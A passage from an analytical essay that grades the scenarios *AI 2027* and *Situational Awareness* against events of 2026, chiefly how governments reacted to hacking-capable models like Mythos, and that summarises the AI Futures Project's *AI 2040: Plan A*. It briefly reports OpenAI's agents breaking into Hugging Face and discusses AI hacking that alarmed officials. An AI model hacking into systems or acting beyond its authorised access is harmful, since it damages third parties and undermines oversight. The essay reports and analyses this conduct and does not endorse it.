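| Hacks almost as well as the best humans (Agent-2) | Mythos, April to June 2026 | Mostly wrong: Trump held back in May, and his administration acted in June |
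| Triples the pace of algorithmic progress (Agent-2) | Uncertain; well below threefold in early 2026 | None yet |

In *AI 2027*, the company that builds Agent-2 briefs the US government about it, and officials are most interested in its hacking ability. The fairest comparison is therefore with a real model that can hack about as well as Agent-2. By that standard, *AI 2027* was right that a briefing would take place, since Anthropic's leaders spoke to the White House about their model in March 2026.

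How well the scenario seems to have described the president also depends on when it is judged. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the AI action plan's priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center. Testing dangerous models was not among them. On May 21 Trump called off his first order on testing, and at that point the scenario would have seemed to describe him very well. As late as June 2, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that neither the race between AI companies nor the one between the superpowers was "in any meaningful sense regulated" (Ferguson 2026). Trump signed the revised order that day, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later.

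The June restriction came about three months after Anthropic's conversation with the White House. In *AI 2027*, three months after the briefing, military staff have joined OpenBrain's security team and everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance. Both governments intervened strongly within about three months, but only the real one acted before anyone had reported a theft or an attack. *AI 2027* was right about who would inform the government, but it underestimated how readily officials would restrict a product as a precaution.

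### What other graders found

Most published scorecards concentrate on technology. The AI Futures Project and FutureSearch graded *AI 2027*, as did the independent tracker, which follows 53 of its predictions. Two reviews of *Situational Awareness* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March and June 2026.

| Scorecard | Method | Result | Stake or use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | Compared real progress in 2025 with the predicted pace | About 65% of the pace on numerical predictions; most others on pace | Graded its own scenario |
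| Tracker of 53 predictions, spring 2026 | Gave each prediction one of six statuses | 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging, 9 not yet testable | AI agents gather evidence and draft updates; a person approves each change of status |
| FutureSearch, April 2026 | Set passages beside news events, without scores | Many close parallels | Helped to write the original timelines forecast |
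| Review of *Situational Awareness*, March 2026 | Checked the essay's main claims theme by theme | AI revenue was the clearest miss | Claude did the substantive analysis, and Gemini criticised it twice |
| Review of *Situational Awareness*, June 2026 | Gave verdicts on eight predictions | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 too early to grade | The reviewer runs a scorecard website and used Claude for research and drafting |

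The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions. Seven concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating, which gave 65%. A simple average of the predictions would have given 75%. The 65% figure contains almost no information about government. The part of the scenario set in 2025 mentions officials in a single sentence, in which OpenBrain reassures them that its model will refuse malicious requests. The graders commented on the model's dangerous abilities but not on the reassurance.

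Government is more prominent in the tracker. Its author's main finding is that risks have arrived before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them, and that the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies are also ahead of schedule. The tracker rates 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, or 61% if the nine that nobody can test yet are excluded. It counts an event that comes a year early as a success, which is reasonable for judging whether the predictions identified the right causes, but a grader who scored strictly by date would count some of the same events as misses.

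FutureSearch discussed government in the most detail and drew the loosest comparisons. It compared the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic to the scene in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In both cases people treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but OpenBrain removes its own staff, whereas the Pentagon punished a company. FutureSearch also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened "exactly" the scenario's use of the Defense Production Act. The scenario's officials would use the act to move computing power to OpenBrain, whereas Hegseth threatened to use it to change Anthropic's terms of service. A long story has many passages that can be matched with the news, and the reviewer admitted having no way to measure how many details were right. The review carries some weight because FutureSearch's forecasters had been the most sceptical contributors in 2025,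 partly because they expected government intervention to slow the companies down. Even so, the reviewer moved the group's forecast for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

The June reviewer left open *Situational Awareness*'s prediction of a government AGI project, noting that national security agencies were becoming more involved but that no such project existed. The reviewer also pointed out that all such scorecards favour numbers over claims about strategy, because concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Readers of the March review made the related objection that it had neglected the arms race with China, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument, and the review's author then added a section on the subject.

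*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, another scorecard, concluded that regulation had come earlier than in the scenario but was weaker, and that the political response was at least a year behind. The state laws fit the conclusion about regulation well. The conclusion about the political response relied on there having been no major public incident, which was no longer true after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

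### Verdicts on the eight claims

The table below uses hacking as the trigger for the claims that *AI 2027* ties to Agent-2. Claims 5 and 7 depend on the much faster pace of AI research that OpenBrain reaches in August 2027.

| Claim | By calendar | By stage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company briefings inform officials | Not due | Mostly right | Anthropic briefed the White House, though Amazon and Hugging Face also raised alarms |
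| 2. The president holds back on industry advice | Not due | Mostly wrong | Trump held back for 12 days, and Commerce soon restricted two models |
| 3. Leverage runs through a defence contract | Right about growth in contracting; use for control not due | Mostly wrong | Contract pressure did not move Anthropic, but an export control worked within hours |
| 4. Only the executive branch can stop a laboratory | Not due | Right so far | Only the Commerce Department has forced a frontier model off the market |
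| 5. The United States tightens chip controls | Right for 2024; August 2027 not due | No verdict | No evidence that research has reached the scenario's stage |
| 6. The White House may override state laws | Not due | Half right | It tried but needed Congress |
| 7. Seizing computing power stays a contingency plan | Not due, and no seizure so far | No verdict | Same trigger as claim 5 |
| 8. A government AGI project begins | Not due until the end of 2028 | Behind so far | A frightening demonstration came, but no project followed |

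Calendar scoring applies only to parts of claims 3 and 5, and both parts pass. In both cases the government acted earlier than the scenarios assumed. The Pentagon signed its agreements with the leading companies more than a year before the scenario's contract. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario put limits on chip exports in mid-2024, while the United States imposed them in late 2022. Grading by exact date would count that as a miss of about a year and a half.

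The stage verdicts are based on a few companies, one administration and less than a year of events. A grader who used research speed as the trigger for Agent-2 would have to withdraw the verdicts on claims 1 to 4 and 6 until better figures were available.

Claim 1 has the best support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise was concentrated in a few companies while the government was "playing catch-up" (CNAS 2025). It also predicted that companies would voluntarily share less as the disadvantages of openness grew. If so, briefings could become less useful even if they remained officials' main source of information.

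The verdict on claim 4 is broader than the evidence supports. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from selling two models, but nobody in government has forced a company to stop training one. No court has stopped a laboratory either, but Judge Lin blocked much of the president and defence secretary's campaign against Anthropic. The executive may be the only branch that can halt a company quickly, but the other branches can limit how it does so.

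It may be too early to judge claim 8 fully, because Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring in $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest estimate in the March review was $60 billion. But he also expected a frightening demonstration of AI to push Washington towards a national project. Mythos was such a demonstration, and officials responded with tests, requests and an export control rather than a national project.

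### Why the scenarios missed

The most important difference from AI 2027 is that Anthropic announced Mythos and put Fable 5 on sale, where outsiders could test it, while the scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, keeps Agent-2 secret. This was partly foreseeable, because AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year in late 2025, close to OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion, and that money comes from selling models. OpenBrain can withhold its best model because its American rivals are three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the real lead was between zero and two months, and a company with such a small lead risks losing customers if it withholds a model. Secrecy may still grow, since Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptography findings in December 2026.

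Aschenbrenner made a related mistake about models with downloadable weights, which he expected to fall behind as American companies guarded their methods. The June reviewer graded this as his one clear error, because the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. This weakens the case for a government project, since guarding a secret is less useful if anyone can download something nearly as good a few months later. One reader replied that the gap was still large enough to sustain an arms race. *AI 2027* includes an open model that matches OpenBrain's older public one, but Chinese laboratories were already publishing strong models when it came out. It was much harder to see in June 2024, when Aschenbrenner wrote, that open models would stay close.

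Anthropic's dispute with the White House explains much of what went wrong with claim 3. *AI 2027* used one fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, "to avoid singling out any one existing company". That was sensible for a story about technology, but it left out a president who is friendly with one leading lab and hostile to another. FutureSearch observed that OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, behaved more like OpenBrain than Anthropic did. Nobody could have predicted in April 2025 that Anthropic and the White House would fall out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it was easier to foresee that several companies with similar models would not all be on equally good terms with the president.

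Officials also competed with one another. In the scenario, advisers disagree about what AGI means, but they act through a single president who usually settles their disputes. Ten officials from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) know about Agent-2 from the start. In late April 2026, by contrast, the NSA was using Mythos while CISA had no access to it, according to the AI Prophecy Index (2026), a website that tracks AI predictions. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, but the White House was negotiating with it. Such divisions let one department restrict a model soon after the president had promised a voluntary scheme. Rivalry between agencies was foreseeable because it is common under every president, but it was not foreseeable which agency would win.

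A change of party explains why the government gave up its reporting powers in January 2025. Aschenbrenner published five months before the presidential election, so he could have allowed for this. *AI 2027* was published after the revocation, so the change of party does not excuse its assumptions. The change also does not explain why the same administration that had ended the reporting duty began restricting models in 2026. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections may yet affect the accuracy of the later chapters of *AI 2027*, in which Congress investigates OpenBrain but never stops it.

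*AI 2027* did predict that people would dislike AI. It has a 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026, and by July 2027 OpenBrain's net approval rating is −35. The scenario's White House calms people with job training and unemployment insurance while it concentrates on the race with China. The scenario did not anticipate that public anger would also lead voters to restrict data centres and state legislators to pass safety laws that the president could not simply cancel. California's vetoed bill had given some warning that states might act.

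### The authors' reply and Plan A

The AI Futures Project has not published a detailed grading of its claims about government. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, came closest in July 2026, when he wrote that the scenario had predicted "something like the fight over Fable". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he cites what he wrote about the scenario in April 2025. He had expected AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism did, creating "intense pressure for government to step in". He did not expect full nationalisation, but thought AI companies would end up in the same category as uranium miners.

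Those were good predictions, and the export control on Fable 5 briefly treated a chatbot like a sensitive material. Alexander also expected officials to restrict open models unless someone found a way to keep people from training them to hack, but officials exempted open-weight models from the August testing framework. His blog post anticipated the conflict better than *AI 2027* did, since no official in the scenario forces a product off the market.

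The scenario's timing is easier to defend. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI would probably automate its own research by 2030, but probably not by the end of 2027. If these forecasts are right, the years that matter most for the scenario's picture of government have not begun.

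The group's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, treats the government quite differently. Without decisive action by the United States and China, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Alexander explains that the authors tried to keep other countries' behaviour realistic, though not Washington's. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, which helps but leaves the race going. Several "Mythos moments" then persuade officials that they are losing control, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates debate five plans:

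- Plan D, the default, is to race ahead as fast as possible.
- Plan C is to slow down slightly while keeping a lead over China.
- Plan B is to slow China down as well, by means that range from strict export controls to sabotage and military strikes.
- Plan A is a deal with China that lets both countries advance cautiously and check on each other.
- Plan S is to shut frontier development down.

The unnamed winner chooses Plan A. The two governments track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips and send all new ones to data centres that both can inspect. Companies must publish the research they do there, so that outsiders can see how they train each model. Each government can destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses, which would keep a renewed race from using all the computing power built up in the meantime.

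The scenario authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at only 5% to 20%, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15% to 18% after the summer's events, and he cut the chance of the default race from 30% to 20%. These figures are the better guide to what he expects from Washington.

Critics have objected most sharply to the politics of Plan A. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan would attract China by giving its companies American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, since candidates competing for angry voters would have strong reason to propose it. Friedman's objection is harder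 to answer. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 to work on joint guardrails, much earlier than in the scenario, but neither offered to share technology or accept inspections.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare he now thinks it unrealistic that almost nothing important happens inside the United States before the scenario's deal with China. He would have Congress regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, because they build largely on American progress. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would already go further than the law the scenario expects in 2027, because it would let officials suspend a model's development.
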